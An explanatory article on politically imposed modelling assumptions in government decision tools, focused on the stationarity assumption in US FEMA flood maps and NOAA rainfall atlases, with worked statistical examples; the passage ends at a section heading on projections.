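# Politically imposed modelling assumptions in public-sector AI decision support

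## What a modelling assumption is and how policy can fix it

Governments use models, some of them AI systems, in many routine decisions, such as how large to make storm drains, which areas to treat as flood zones, whom to detain, what grade to give a pupil and which grants to cancel. Each model is built on assumptions, which are things taken as given. Usually an analyst chose them because better data was lacking or to keep the calculation manageable, and will drop them when better evidence arrives. A politically imposed modelling assumption is one that a legislature, minister or manager has fixed, so evidence alone cannot change it. Such assumptions matter because people who act on a model's output often cannot tell them from findings. To judge a particular case, a reader needs to know who imposed the assumption, where in the tool it was, who could see it and what brought it to light.

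### The terms

The Government Analysis Function's *AQuA Book* (2025), which guides UK civil servants in checking their analysis, defines a model as a tool for studying some part of the real world. Many models combine theories with assumptions to turn input data into numerical estimates.

A modelling assumption is something the model takes as given instead of estimating. A journey planner that shows a twelve-minute walk has assumed a walking speed, perhaps 5 km an hour, instead of timing the user. All modellers need such shortcuts. *Modeling Social Systems* (2025) notes that even the choice of which factors to include often rests on a subjective judgement about what is relevant, measurable and available. Careful analysts write their assumptions down. The sample entries in Best Practice and Impact's *Assumptions and decision log guide*, a template for such records, include the assumptions that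 the data represent the population and that the collection method has not changed over time. Other assumptions go unrecorded because nobody noticed making them.

A decision-support tool is a model, map, score or AI system whose output officials use when making decisions. It may recommend an action or only provide information. For example, a council's duty officer may check a road-temperature forecast before sending out gritting lorries. Other tools rank people. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) describes North American homelessness services that use risk predictions to decide whom to help first, and schools that use similar tools to choose pupils for extra support.

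An imposed assumption is a modelling assumption that a law, order, direction, contract or management decision requires or forbids, regardless of the evidence. Suppose every driver knows that a cross-town bus takes 35 minutes at rush hour, but the city's contract with the operator fixes the running time at 25. The scheduling software will produce a timetable in which all the connections work, and the buses will run late every evening. A scheduler who had only guessed 25 minutes could correct the figure after a week of late buses, but changing the contract's figure requires renegotiation.

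An imposed assumption is one that would stay in place even if it were false. It may still be true, and it may have been the best estimate available when it was imposed. It is also normal for some assumptions to come from above. The Government Analysis Function expects some to come from the commissioner, the person who asked for the analysis, and asks for a log showing who made each one, why, and who signed it off.

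### Policy choices and claims of fact

Governments are entitled to fix many of the assumptions in their models. In the 1960s the US government decided to base its National Flood Insurance Program on the flood that has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any one year. The US Geological Survey explains in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* that 1% seemed a fair balance between protecting the public and regulating too strictly. That balance is a value judgement, and river measurements can't show that 1% is right and 0.5% wrong. A stricter standard makes people safer, but it also makes building more expensive and leaves less land usable. People disagree about how much safety is worth, and voters can remove elected officials who strike the balance badly. *The "Bad Science" Fiction* (2003), an article on environmental regulation, says that setting a pollution standard starts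 with a similar judgement. The agency, or often Congress, must decide how much human risk it will tolerate, which science alone can't settle, and the work then alternates between science and policy.

Policy choices are also built into the tools themselves. If two groups of 50 applicants compete for 50 places in supported housing, and one group is in greater need, the strict ranking that Moon and Guha analyse gives that group all 50 places. Weights of 60 and 40 would give the needier group 30 places and the other group 20. Better data on the applicants will not show which rule is correct.

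The claim that the 1% flood on this river is the same size as it was in 1970 is true or false regardless of how anyone votes. USGS lists new paving, new reservoirs, other changes in land use and long-term climate patterns among the things that can make it false. A legislature can order every agency in the state to use the 1970 figure, but the order has no effect on the river.

There are respectable reasons for such orders. A fixed figure lets builders plan, treats neighbouring towns alike and keeps analysts from slipping their own preferences into the number. If it is openly labelled as a convention ("for this permit, use the 1970 figure"), it need not deceive anyone. But figures get reused outside their original context, and a home buyer who sees this one on a map will take it for an estimate of what the river does. A worse problem is that a frozen fact can undo the policy choice it was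 supposed to serve. Suppose legislators vote to protect people against the 1% flood and also order the use of a figure that has become too low. The town ends up protected only against, say, the 3% flood. Perhaps 3% would have been a defensible standard, but nobody proposed it or has to answer for it.

The opposite confusion arises when officials present a value judgement as if science had dictated it. The classic account is Wagner's *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995), which argues, as quoted in Conrad's *The Reverse Science Charade* (2003), that agencies exaggerate what science contributed to their standards for toxic substances "in order to avoid accountability for the underlying policy decisions". Conrad, a lawyer for the American Chemistry Council, which had an interest in how agencies set such standards, nonetheless called Wagner's article one of the most significant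 of its decade in the field and judged its evidence ample. Both confusions leave citizens unable to tell which parts of a decision to dispute with data and which to dispute by voting.

In 1983 the US National Research Council recommended that regulators keep a clear conceptual distinction between assessing risks and choosing what to do about them. The psychologist Fischhoff, in *Risk*, a guide written for a later committee of the same council, supported this aim but doubted that complete separation would ever be possible, because whoever defines the problem has already decided which facts count. In one of the guide's examples, American coal mines had become much safer over thirty years when measured by accidental deaths per ton, but slightly more dangerous when measured by accidental deaths per employee. The measures differed because each miner now dug more coal, and choosing between them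 is a policy question.

*Models and numbers* (2021), a paper on the use of models in the pandemic, calls the choice of what a model keeps and leaves out political, and asks modellers to make such choices explicit. If that is right, every model has politics in it, but the coal example suggests that some imposed assumptions are still a distinct problem. Whether "mining has become safer" depends on the unit somebody picks, but once the unit is picked, the death records determine the answer. An imposed assumption is troubling when the records ought to determine the answer and an authority has prevented them from doing so.

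### The forms an imposition takes

An authority can fix an assumption in at least six ways.

- Required method: a law or rule names the calculation that analysts must use.
- Forbidden method: a law or rule bars a calculation, or bars officials from acting on its result.
- Moratorium: an authority freezes new estimates for a period, and the old ones stay in force meanwhile.
- Removed output: someone deletes a possible answer from the tool, so that no input can produce it.
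- Undefined term: an instruction turns on a word that nobody has defined, and whoever or whatever runs the tool supplies a meaning.
- Withheld funding: a legislature or agency does not pay for an update, and the old assumption carries on by default.

Withheld funding fits the definition a little loosely, since legislators with competing demands on the budget may have had no view about rainfall or rivers. It belongs on the list because it affects the model in the same way, in that new evidence exists, or could exist, but cannot enter the model until someone in authority acts. The forms also differ in how easy they are to trace. A required method is normally written in a statute or manual that anyone can look up, whereas a deleted output may leave no record outside the software.

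### Stationarity and the 100-year flood

The 1% flood is a common modelling assumption in public works. It is popularly called the 100-year flood because a flood of that size or larger comes once in 100 years on average. USGS's *100 year flood* page similarly defines a 100-year storm as a rainfall event with a 1% chance of occurring in any year. The name "100-year flood" misleads people into expecting 100 years without another after each one, but in 1,000 years of records USGS would expect about ten such floods, some 15 or fewer years apart and others 150 or more.

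To estimate the size of the 100-year flood, hydrologists take the highest flow of each year at a river gauge, fit a probability curve to those yearly peaks, and read off the flow that has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year. This works only if future years follow the same curve as the recorded ones. The assumption that the probabilities of extremes do not change over time is called stationarity. Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008), in *Stationarity is dead*, described it as the idea that natural systems fluctuate "within an unchanging envelope of variability", and noted that it runs through the training and practice of water engineers. They argued that climate change had gone far enough for the profession to stop using it as the default. Nonstationarity, the assumption that the probabilities do change, is still new to official practice. NOAA, the US agency that publishes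 the national rainfall estimates, describes its new atlas as a shift from stationarity to nonstationarity.

An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose that in some town the heaviest one-day rainfall of each year follows a Gumbel distribution, a curve that hydrologists often fit to yearly maxima. It has two settings. The location, here 80 mm, is the value around which the yearly maxima cluster most thickly, and the scale, here 20 mm, governs how widely they spread. The chance that a year's maximum stays at or below *x* millimetres is

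exp(−exp(−(*x* − 80) / 20)).

The 100-year storm is the *x* that makes this chance 0.99. That is 80 + 4.6 × 20 = 172 mm, where 4.6 is −ln(−ln 0.99). The town builds drains that can handle 172 mm. The chance that at least one storm exceeds their capacity in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%, the same figure USGS gives for a flood reaching a house in the 100-year floodplain during a 30-year mortgage.

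Suppose climate change raises the location by 20 mm, to 100, and leaves the scale the same. The drains still cope with 172 mm, but that is now 3.6 scale units above the location. Since exp(−exp(−3.6)) is about 0.973, the yearly chance of a storm that exceeds their capacity rises from 1% to 2.7%. The old 100-year storm is now roughly a 37-year storm. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one such storm is 56%, or about 41% if the rise comes in evenly over that period. The new 100-year storm is 192 mm, only 12% bigger than the old one, so a modest increase in storm size goes with a large increase in how often storms exceed the drains' capacity.

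The town will not quickly discover its mistake from the weather. Yearly maxima drawn from this curve have a standard deviation of about 26 mm, more than the shift itself, so one or two bad storms prove little. Real floods are also irregular. On the Embarras River in Illinois, the gaps between "10-year floods" ranged from 4 to 28 years over a 98-year period, according to USGS. Anyone who defends the old figure can attribute a run of bad storms to luck, and for some time may be right. Refitting the same curve to newer data doesn't help much either. An analyst who pooled 70 years from before the shift with ten from after it would get about 177 mm, still well short of 192 mm, because the method treats all 80 years as draws from one unchanging climate.

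Of the routes listed above, an authority could require a stationary fit, forbid methods that allow for a trend, freeze the official figure, or not pay for a new study. Any of these could keep the town's figure near 172 mm, and the drainage engineer would get much the same number in each case.

### Why an omission is harder to see than an error

Suppose a sceptical councillor has the town's figure checked. The checker refits the curve to the old record, gets 172 mm and finds no mistake. The Government Analysis Function distinguishes verification, which means checking that an analysis meets its specification, from validation, which means checking that it suits how people use it. A model with an imposed omission can pass verification because the omission is in the specification.

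Error bars do not help much either. For one spot on the Big Piney River in Missouri, USGS is 90% sure that the 1% flood would reach between 20.6 and 22.85 feet. *Ethical considerations in infectious disease modelling for public health policy* (2025) warns that, in general, ranges of this kind often leave out the uncertainty that comes from a misspecified model or from changes that invalidate its assumptions. A range can therefore make an output look more complete than a single number would, and make a gap harder to suspect.

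An error usually shows up as a total that doesn't add up or a prediction that misses, but nothing on the page reveals an omission. The same paper on disease modelling gives the example of school closures. A model of closures might forecast infections very well but contain nothing about pupils' mental health. Unless the modellers state that exclusion, decision makers are liable to overestimate the benefit of closing schools.

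People are bad at noticing such gaps even when something prompts them to look. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports an experiment in which students studied a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start. One group saw six kinds of fault plus a category for all other problems, and put 7.8% of failures under "other". A second group saw the diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. To allow for the missing branches, they should have put 46.8% under "other", but they put only twice as much there as the first group did and spread the rest over the faults they could see. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. In a follow-up study, people who saw a pruned diagram also judged starting failures less likely overall.

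Officials using government models are probably even less likely to notice omissions than the participants who were shown the diagram of car faults. That diagram included a line marked "all other problems", and the mechanics knew cars. An official reading a flood map or a risk score seldom has such a prompt or comparable expertise. People also tend to expect the future to resemble the past, so a model that assumes stationarity leaves out the same changes they would overlook. Slovic and colleagues cite the geographer Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that people living on flood plains limited their forecasts to their recent experience and saw the future "as a mirror of that past".

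Specialists have developed ways to look for unstated assumptions and omitted variables. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012) recommends "assumption hunting", in which analysts list the assumptions behind each step of a calculation and give most scrutiny to those that have weak support and a strong influence on the result. In the invented town, stationarity would come near the top of that list. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) suggests that journals and agencies ask modellers which variables they included and which they excluded. Both methods depend on an institution that wants the answer. In one case cited in the 2012 paper, the modellers spelled out their assumptions, and stakeholders found them implausible or contentious and largely rejected the model as a tool for policy. An office whose assumptions came from a minister may well prefer to avoid that risk.

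## US federal flood maps

In the United States, the 1% flood, which has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year, determines who must buy flood insurance and how high a new house must stand. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) shows the area it would cover on Flood Insurance Rate Maps for the National Flood Insurance Program, which Congress created in 1968. The maps assume stationarity, meaning that the probability of flooding does not change over time, and the rules that maintain this assumption are public.

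### How FEMA makes a map

For land beside a river, the work starts with the curve that hydrologists fit to a gauge's yearly peak flows. They follow the federal guideline known as Bulletin 17C, which England, Cohn and colleagues published as *Guidelines for determining flood flow frequency* (2018). The analyst takes the base-10 logarithm of each yearly peak and computes the mean of these logarithms, their standard deviation and their skew, which measures how lopsided they are. The 1% flow is then

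10^(mean + *K* × standard deviation),

where *K* comes from a curve called the log-Pearson Type III distribution and depends on the skew. Take an invented river with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Its middling yearly peak is about 3,200 cubic feet per second. With no skew, *K* is 2.33 and the 1% flow is about 12,100. With a skew of 0.4, *K* is 2.62 and the answer rises to about 14,200. Because a few decades of records pin down the skew poorly, analysts average the river's own value with one for the region.

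Many streams have no gauge. For these, analysts use data from similar rivers, or take the rainfall for a storm with a 1% chance of occurring in any year from federal estimates and model how much of it runs off into the channel.

A hydraulic model then uses the flow, the shape of the channel and valley, the bridges and culverts, and the roughness of the ground to calculate how high the water would stand at each point along the river. That height is the base flood elevation. Mapmakers include land below it in the Special Flood Hazard Area, the official 1% zone. On the coast, simulated storm surges and waves replace the river flow, but the frequency of the storms still comes from past records.

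### What the zone triggers

Homeowners with federally backed mortgages must carry flood insurance if they live inside the flood zone. Insurance is optional outside it, and many people think the danger ends at the boundary. *FEMA flood maps cause 'misunderstanding' among some homeowners* (ABC News, 2026) describes the case of Liz Barker, whose house in Swannanoa, North Carolina, was outside the zone. Barker looked into insurance after a storm in 2021 but decided that the cost was too high for the risk. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded her house up to the attic. Floodwater reached the gutters of 24 homes on the street, and only one of those families had flood insurance.

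The zone also governs construction. Residents can buy federal flood insurance only if their community adopts FEMA's minimum building and land-use rules, which generally require a new house in the zone to have its lowest floor at or above the base flood elevation. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and the Association of State Floodplain Managers note in their *Petition Requesting That The Federal Emergency Management Agency Amend Its Regulations* (2021) that planners also consult the maps when they site hospitals, highways and water treatment plants. Researchers have also trained machine-learning flood models on the maps.

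FEMA's Flood Insurance Rate Maps no longer have much effect on insurance rates. In 2021 the agency began to price each building separately, using models that include flooding from heavy rain, which the maps leave out.

### Where the past-only assumption is written

FEMA has always mapped existing conditions. Its 1995 guidelines required contractors to map the conditions planned to exist within 12 months of the draft study. Contractors could include a flood channel already under construction, but not twenty years of future suburban growth.

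FEMA's *Changes to General Provisions and Communities Eligible for the Sale of Insurance* (2001), a federal regulation, lets a community ask FEMA to add a second outline to its flood map, showing the 1% floodplain under future conditions. The outline is for information only and triggers no compulsory insurance or federal building rules. "Future conditions" has a narrow meaning, because FEMA wrote the rule for growing towns whose new roofs and roads would send more water into the rivers. During the consultation, some respondents asked FEMA to count expected changes in the frequency and severity of rainfall, and one asked for projected sea-level rise. FEMA answered both requests by saying that the outline was meant to support local land-use decisions.

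Another rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), bars FEMA from revising a map "based on the effects of proposed projects or future conditions", with no exception for good evidence. FEMA's *BLE and Letters of Map Revision (LOMRs)*, a guide for people seeking map changes, repeats that the maps rest on existing conditions at the time of the analysis.

Bulletin 17C is more flexible than the mapping regulation. In it, England and colleagues assume stationarity but advise analysts to account for climate change where there is enough evidence to quantify its effect, for example by letting the curve's parameters vary from year to year. However, they evaluated no method for this, and they require anyone who departs from the standard procedure to justify doing so and show the standard result for comparison. An analyst who assumes stationarity has much less to explain. The National Academies'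 *Improving American River Flood Frequency Analyses* (1999) listed "institutional adherence to engineering practice guidelines" among the reasons the assumption persisted, along with short records and the lack of a formal alternative. USGS now publishes work on alternatives, such as *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis Using Regression in the North-Central United States*. The mapping regulation therefore fully imposes its assumption, while stationarity in Bulletin 17C is closer to a professional habit that is hard to change.

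### What Congress asked for in 2012

The Biggert-Waters Flood Insurance Reform Act of 2012 requires FEMA, when updating flood maps, to include relevant federal data on "future changes in sea levels, precipitation, and intensity of hurricanes". It also created the Technical Mapping Advisory Council to recommend how the maps could use the best available climate science, and required FEMA to incorporate the council's work in later updates. The Natural Resources Defense Council and the Association of State Floodplain Managers read these provisions as imposing a legal duty that FEMA has not met.

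FEMA has some room to argue about what it means to "include" data in an update, which could mean moving the edge of the zone or publishing an extra layer beside it. In December 2015, the council advised FEMA to provide information on future conditions for coasts and rivers, state how uncertain that information was, and test it in demonstration projects. FEMA ran some pilots. But in *How Federal Flood Maps Ignore the Risks Of Climate Change* (Childress and Worth, 2016), Roy Wright, then the official in charge of flood insurance, said that the maps showed "today's risk" and that FEMA mapped future risk only for communities that requested it. This arrangement was still the same as in 2001, four years after the Act.

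The reaction to the same Act shows why FEMA might hesitate. The Act allowed the agency to raise premiums so that the insurance program could cover its costs. Homeowners were furious, many of them still recovering from Hurricane Sandy in New York and New Jersey, and Congress reversed some of the increases in 2014. Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, told Childress and Worth that people generally agreed with the theory of better mapping, but that it failed in practice because of the outcry from constituents.

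### Appeals and amendments

Individual maps are also subject to political influence. Communities and owners have 90 days to appeal a new map before it takes effect. After that, according to FEMA's notices of changed flood elevations, requests for reconsideration must be based on changed conditions or new scientific or technical data.

New York City appealed the flood maps that FEMA proposed in January 2015 to replace maps based largely on a 1983 study. The city's engineers argued that FEMA had mishandled winter storms and tides. They calculated that it had set flood levels more than two feet too high in many areas and had wrongly put some 26,000 buildings and 170,000 residents in the flood zone. FEMA agreed in October 2016 to redo the maps. Meanwhile, insurance requirements stayed with the older maps, but the city applied the higher 2015 levels in its building code, even though it did not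 want residents to have to insure against them. The city had an obvious interest in sparing its residents the premiums, but the appeal concerned how to model storms of the kind already on record, and FEMA accepted the criticism, so it is hard to call the appeal interference.

FEMA's 2011 map put many of the buildings at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp on the Guadalupe River in Texas, in the 1% zone. After the flood of 4 July 2025 killed 27 campers and counsellors, the Associated Press reported that FEMA had removed 15 of the buildings from the zone in 2013 and 15 more in 2019 and 2020, each time at the camp's request. Experts told the AP that the flood far exceeded the 1% event on the map, so a stricter map might not have prevented the deaths. The removals still matter because an owner can usually get a building out of the zone by showing that the ground around it is at or above the mapped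 base flood elevation, which may be too low. If the map puts the 1% flood at 1,800 feet above sea level and a cabin stands at 1,801 feet, FEMA will correctly follow its own rules and remove the cabin from the zone. But if the true 1% level is now 1,803 feet, a 1% flood would put two feet of water around the cabin.

The procedure also favours corrections that remove properties from the zone. An owner inside the zone saves money by paying a surveyor to get out of it, but hardly anyone outside has a reason to pay to be added. The ban on revisions for future conditions would prevent a community from enlarging the zone to account for expected rainfall.

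### The standard for public projects

Separate rules cover federally funded projects, such as schools, roads and the rebuilding of public buildings after disasters. An order that President Carter signed in 1977 tells agencies to avoid building in the 1% floodplain where they can. The Federal Flood Risk Management Standard is stricter, but whether it applies has depended on who is president.

| Date | President | Action |
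|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2015 | Obama | Creates the standard (Executive Order 13690) |
| 15 August 2017 | Trump | Revokes it (13807), ten days before Hurricane Harvey reached Texas |
| 20 May 2021 | Biden | Restores it (14030) |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump | Revokes the order that restored it (14148) |

FEMA's own rule applying the standard took effect only in September 2024, and the agency stopped enforcing it in March 2025.

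The standard let agencies choose among three methods: using climate projections to work out the future floodplain, building to the 0.2% flood, or adding height to the existing base flood elevation. The added height was two feet for ordinary projects and three for critical ones such as hospitals. It is a safety margin that requires no forecast, and how large a margin taxpayers should fund is a policy choice that presidents are entitled to make and reverse. Revoking the standard did not forbid agencies from using projections, but it removed the instruction to do so, and in most places they again default to maps of existing conditions.

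### How much the maps miss

Critics often quote a single figure for the gap between the maps and the real risk. Such figures usually combine the effects of old data, kinds of flooding that FEMA does not map, and future change. Only the part due to future change results from the rule that the maps use only past data.

The best-known measure of outdated data comes from a September 2017 audit by the Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department. It examined FEMA's own count of the miles of river and coast whose flood studies were new, updated or confirmed as still valid. At the end of 2016 the figure was 42%, against a goal of 80%. The audit did not show that the studies for the other 58% were wrong, since many of those miles were only waiting for a check, but news reports claimed that only 42% of flood maps were adequate. Even a new study assumes stationarity,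 so passing the check is little guide to future flooding.

The maps rely on old data mostly because of limited funding. Childress and Worth found that about 15% of the maps dated from the 1970s or 1980s, and that New Orleans was still using one from 1984. For years Congress gave FEMA less than $100 million a year for updates. For 2016 the president requested $400 million and Congress approved $312 million.

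*Estimates of present and future flood risk in the conterminous United States* (Wing, Bates and colleagues, 2018) modelled river and rainfall flooding across the whole country, including small streams. It estimated that 41 million people were in the 1% floodplain under present conditions, against 13 million on FEMA's maps. First Street, a company that sells climate-risk data, estimated in 2020 that 14.6 million properties were at significant risk of flooding, about 6 million more than FEMA showed.

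Insurance records can be used to check flood maps without relying on another model. *Flood Risk Delineation in the United States* (Blessing, Sebastian and Brody, 2017) compared the map of one watershed near Houston with insured losses from five floods between 1999 and 2009. About three quarters of the losses were outside the 1% zone, although none of the storms reached the 1% level of rainfall. This is strong evidence against one map in flat, heavily built land. Nationally, FEMA put the share of claims from outside the zone at about 25% in 2001, which is much weaker evidence. Even a perfect map would leave many claims outside the zone, because far more buildings are there and some of them flood in storms rarer than the 1% event.

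*Inequitable patterns of US flood risk in the Anthropocene* (2022), another study led by Wing, is more useful for assessing future change alone. It estimated that average yearly flood losses would rise 26%, from about $32 billion in 2020 to about $41 billion in 2050, under a mid-range greenhouse gas emissions scenario. Although this compares dollars with headcounts, it suggests that, nationally, the maps now miss more of today's flooding than climate change will add by mid-century. The reverse may be true on low coasts, where each foot of sea-level rise adds about a foot to the flood level.

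The Michigan floods of spring 2026 show how the gaps combine. Record April rain fell on record March snow, and flooding in many places exceeded the level with a 1% chance of occurring in any year. *No maps, no insurance* (Webber and Wildeman, 2026) reports from Black Lake, which lies across two counties. FEMA last mapped one of them in 2012 and has never mapped most of the other. Diane Peterman, who lives on the shore, tried three times to buy flood insurance and was told each time that it was not available, although the township takes part in the federal program. First Street counts four times as many Michigan properties at significant risk as FEMA does. A single wet spring cannot prove that the odds of flooding have changed, but the climate scientist Richard Rood told Webber and Wildeman that it was more appropriate to consider such storms "typical of the climate of the future".

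Gaps in the maps can also distort FEMA's National Risk Index, which gives each community one score for all natural hazards. According to Chad Berginnis, who directs the Association of State Floodplain Managers, the index assumes no flood risk wherever FEMA has drawn no floodplain map. An official who consults the index cannot tell when a low score reflects a missing map.

### The case for mapping present risk

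FEMA has reasonable grounds for mapping current rather than future flood risk. A flood policy lasts a year, so its terms ought to reflect this year's risk. Requiring people to insure now against the flood risk of 2060 would overcharge them for decades. The zone boundary also determines what people may build and whether they must buy insurance, and an owner who challenges it can check a survey and a gauge record more easily than a climate projection. In 2001, FEMA cited uncertainty as a reason for declining to attach insurance or building requirements to future floodplains. Communities may adopt stricter rules than FEMA's, and those that do can earn their residents a discount on premiums.

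There are some statistical grounds for caution. Yu, Cohn and Stedinger (2015), in *Estimating Non-stationary Flood Risk in a Changing Climate*, point out that ignoring a real trend can badly bias a flood estimate, while estimating the trend makes the result more variable. Cohn and Stedinger also co-wrote Bulletin 17C. If the invented river has 50 years of records and the analyst assumes no trend, the median yearly peak has a standard error of about 8%. Fitting a straight-line trend and extending it 30 years beyond the last record raises the standard error to about 37%. A real increase of 12% over the 50 years would be far too small to detect in this record.

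Independent models do not remove uncertainty about individual houses. *National-Scale Flood Hazard Data Unfit for Urban Risk Management* (Schubert, Mach and Sanders, 2024) compared First Street's data for Los Angeles with a model that represents the city's drains in detail. The two had only about a one in four chance of agreeing on which properties were at risk.

These arguments for mapping only present-day flood risk are strong for insurance but weak for construction. A house built this year will probably still be there in 2080, and its floor height is expensive to change. The same map line sets both the insurance duty and the floor height, so a good reason for basing insurance on present risk has also held back building rules. Uncertainty about the size of a change does not make zero the best guess, particularly for sea level, which is rising at almost every American tide gauge outside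 Alaska. The extra two or three feet in the federal flood standard was one way to act without a precise forecast.

England separates its maps of future flood risk from the zones used in planning. In 2025 the Environment Agency, which maps flood risk there, added climate scenarios to its official maps. Anyone can now look up an address and see the risk from rivers, the sea and heavy rain, both today and later in the century. These scenarios cover the whole country without towns having to request them. As in the US, the zones that planners first use to decide how to treat a site are still based on present-day probabilities, but planning policy requires developers in risky areas to allow for climate change in their own flood assessments.

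### Mapping in late 2026

FEMA has not made a comparable change. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that the maps might not reflect the best climate science or heavy rainfall. *Not in a FEMA Flood Zone?* (Yu, 2026) said in November that even updated maps typically rely on historical data. About two thirds of the country's streams, rivers and coastlines have no flood map, although some of them run through empty federal land that nobody plans to map. Berginnis's association estimates that finishing the maps would cost $4 billion to $12 billion.

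FEMA lost nearly 20% of its workforce in 2025, including about a quarter of its permanent and most senior staff. Christopher Currie, who audits FEMA for the Government Accountability Office, told Webber and Wildeman that the agency would have to divert resources from programs such as mapping when several disasters struck at once. Brown (2026) reported in *FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain* that by September 2026 the agency was rebuilding after a year of upheaval. When Webber and Wildeman asked in June whether FEMA was updating its mapping methods, it replied that the maps were "snapshots in time" but did not answer the question.

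## US rainfall estimates and building codes

The federal rainfall estimates that FEMA's mapmakers use for streams without gauges come from Atlas 14, which NOAA has published region by region since 2004. Engineers use the same estimates to size storm drains, culverts and roofs, so the atlas affects many structures that no flood map covers. Atlas 14 assumes stationarity, meaning that the probability of extreme rainfall does not change over time. NOAA is preparing a successor, Atlas 15, that drops this assumption. In 2025 the Commerce Department, which oversees NOAA, suspended work on the part that projects future rainfall.

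### From rain gauge to design storm

For each rain gauge, NOAA's analysts take the heaviest rainfall of every year, separately for durations from five minutes to 60 days, and fit a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution to these yearly maxima. Like the Gumbel distribution, the GEV has location and scale parameters, but it also has a shape parameter, which governs how quickly very large storms become rare. A few decades of rainfall at one gauge are not enough to estimate a once-a-century storm reliably, so the analysts take only the average yearly maximum from the gauge itself and estimate the rest of the curve from gauges in the surrounding region. They then interpolate between gauges to cover the map. The fitting assumes stationarity, so a storm from 1950 counts exactly as much as one from 2015.

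The result is a table of rainfall depths, and the depth an engineer takes from it is the design storm. *Predicting Future Precipitation Intensity, Duration and Frequency*, a bulletin from the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), gives the example of Louisville airport, where the 50-year storm brings 3.16 inches in two hours or 6.15 inches in 24 hours.

NOAA's analysts check their rainfall records carefully, but these checks cannot expose a false assumption of stationarity. The *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026) describes how the 11.10 inches that fell on Murfreesboro, North Carolina, during Hurricane Floyd in 1999 had entered the archive as 1.10 inches. The analysts corrected the error using the observer's handwritten form.

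The estimates are also old in many places. Those in force for Ohio, Pennsylvania, New Jersey and 15 other states or districts date from 2004, those for Texas from 2018 and those for Montana from 2024. Washington and Oregon have no Atlas 14 volume at all. These differences are mostly due to how updates were funded. NOAA says that states and other users used to pay for updates to their own regions, and that the Bipartisan Infrastructure Law gave it the first direct federal money for the work in 2022. Later that year Congress authorised a program to update the estimates at least every ten years, but the infrastructure money was a single payment.

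NOAA has kept producing stationary estimates in the meantime. In July 2022 it began a new Atlas 14 volume for six eastern states and Washington, DC. The volume uses the fitting method developed for Atlas 15 but leaves out the changes over time. NOAA's *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2025) calls this a "stationary analog".

### How rules copy the numbers

Cities and states have written these estimates into building codes and development plans, and engineers must consult them when designing culverts and storm drains, according to the Daily Herald's *NOAA was developing tool to help communities prepare for extreme rainfall*, a reprinted *Washington Post* story. A drainage rule usually specifies a storm frequency. The ASCE bulletin's examples are the 25-year storm for simple projects where water may run over the road, and the 500-year storm for major buildings or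 bridges. The frequency is a policy choice, but the rainfall in a storm of that frequency is a factual claim that the rule takes from the atlas.

For a small site, engineers commonly estimate the peak flow into a drain as

*C* × *i* × *A*,

where *C* is the share of rain that runs off, *i* is the rainfall intensity in inches per hour and *A* is the area in acres. A ten-acre car park with a *C* of 0.9 and a design storm of 4 inches per hour produces about 36 cubic feet per second. If the true storm is 20% heavier, the flow is also 20% higher, about 43. The error in the atlas passes undiluted into the drain. But the capacity of a full pipe grows with its diameter raised to the power 8/3, so carrying 20% more water takes a pipe only about 7% wider. That is cheap before anyone fills in the trench and expensive afterwards. Dan Walker, a geologist who co-chairs a task force of ASCE and NOAA, says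 in ASCE's *Good news for engineers* (2025) that much American infrastructure has a working life of 50 to 100 years.

NOAA published an estimate that assumed stationarity and left its application to others. The council cited the estimate in its rule, which imposed the assumption, and the engineer followed the rule. None of them decided that stationarity was right for the car park. An engineer may design for more rain than the rule requires, but the developer has little reason to pay for it. Corrections are also slow to take effect, because ASCE expects each state, regional and local agency to adopt Atlas 15 on its own schedule, and a rule that cites Atlas 14 by name will need an amendment first.

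### A distribution tied to global temperature

Atlas 15 is planned in two volumes. Volume 1 estimates present-day rainfall from gauge records, allowing for any trend in them, and Volume 2 uses climate models to project those estimates into the future. *NOAA Atlas 15 Pilot Technical Report* (Perica, Hanrahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and its trial in Montana.

For Volume 1 they kept the GEV distribution but let it move. The chance that the heaviest rainfall of year *t* stays at or below a depth *z* is

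exp{−[1 − ξ(*z* − μ(*t*)) / σ(*t*)]^(1/ξ)},

where the location μ and the scale σ depend on the year:

μ(*t*) = *a*₁ × *M* × [1 + *a*₂ × *G*(*t*)]

σ(*t*) = *b*₁ × *M* × [1 + *b*₂ × *G*(*t*)].

*M* is the average yearly maximum at the site. *G*(*t*) is the 30-year average of global warming around year *t*, relative to 1851–1900, and was about 1.1°C in 2023. The shape ξ is the same in all years because a single extreme storm can distort its estimate. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes the Gumbel curve. The 1% storm for a given year is the depth at which the formula gives a probability of 0.99.

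The analysts choose the coefficients that make the recorded storms most probable. If *a*₂ and *b*₂ were both 0.07, every design storm would grow by 7% of its preindustrial size for each degree of warming. If both were zero, the estimates would not depend on the year, as in the stationary model. The method therefore does not assume that storms have become heavier, and Perica and colleagues estimated that they have become lighter in parts of Montana.

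A trend is hard to detect at one gauge, so the analysts pool records from gauges up to 160 km away. They give each gauge four weights between 0 and 1, based on its distance, its elevation, its typical rainfall and any mountains in between. The gauge's overall weight is the product of the four, so a zero on any of them excludes it.

To test whether the extra coefficients were justified, Perica and colleagues compared the two models on a score that rewards a close fit to the data and penalises complexity. The model with a trend scored better where rainfall had changed most. The stationary model scored better where rainfall had hardly changed, and they called the trend model unnecessarily complex in those places. The new estimates were generally within about 20% of those in Atlas 14, some higher and some lower. Perica and colleagues expect larger and mostly upward trends in the Midwest and the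 East.

### Projecting the estimates forward

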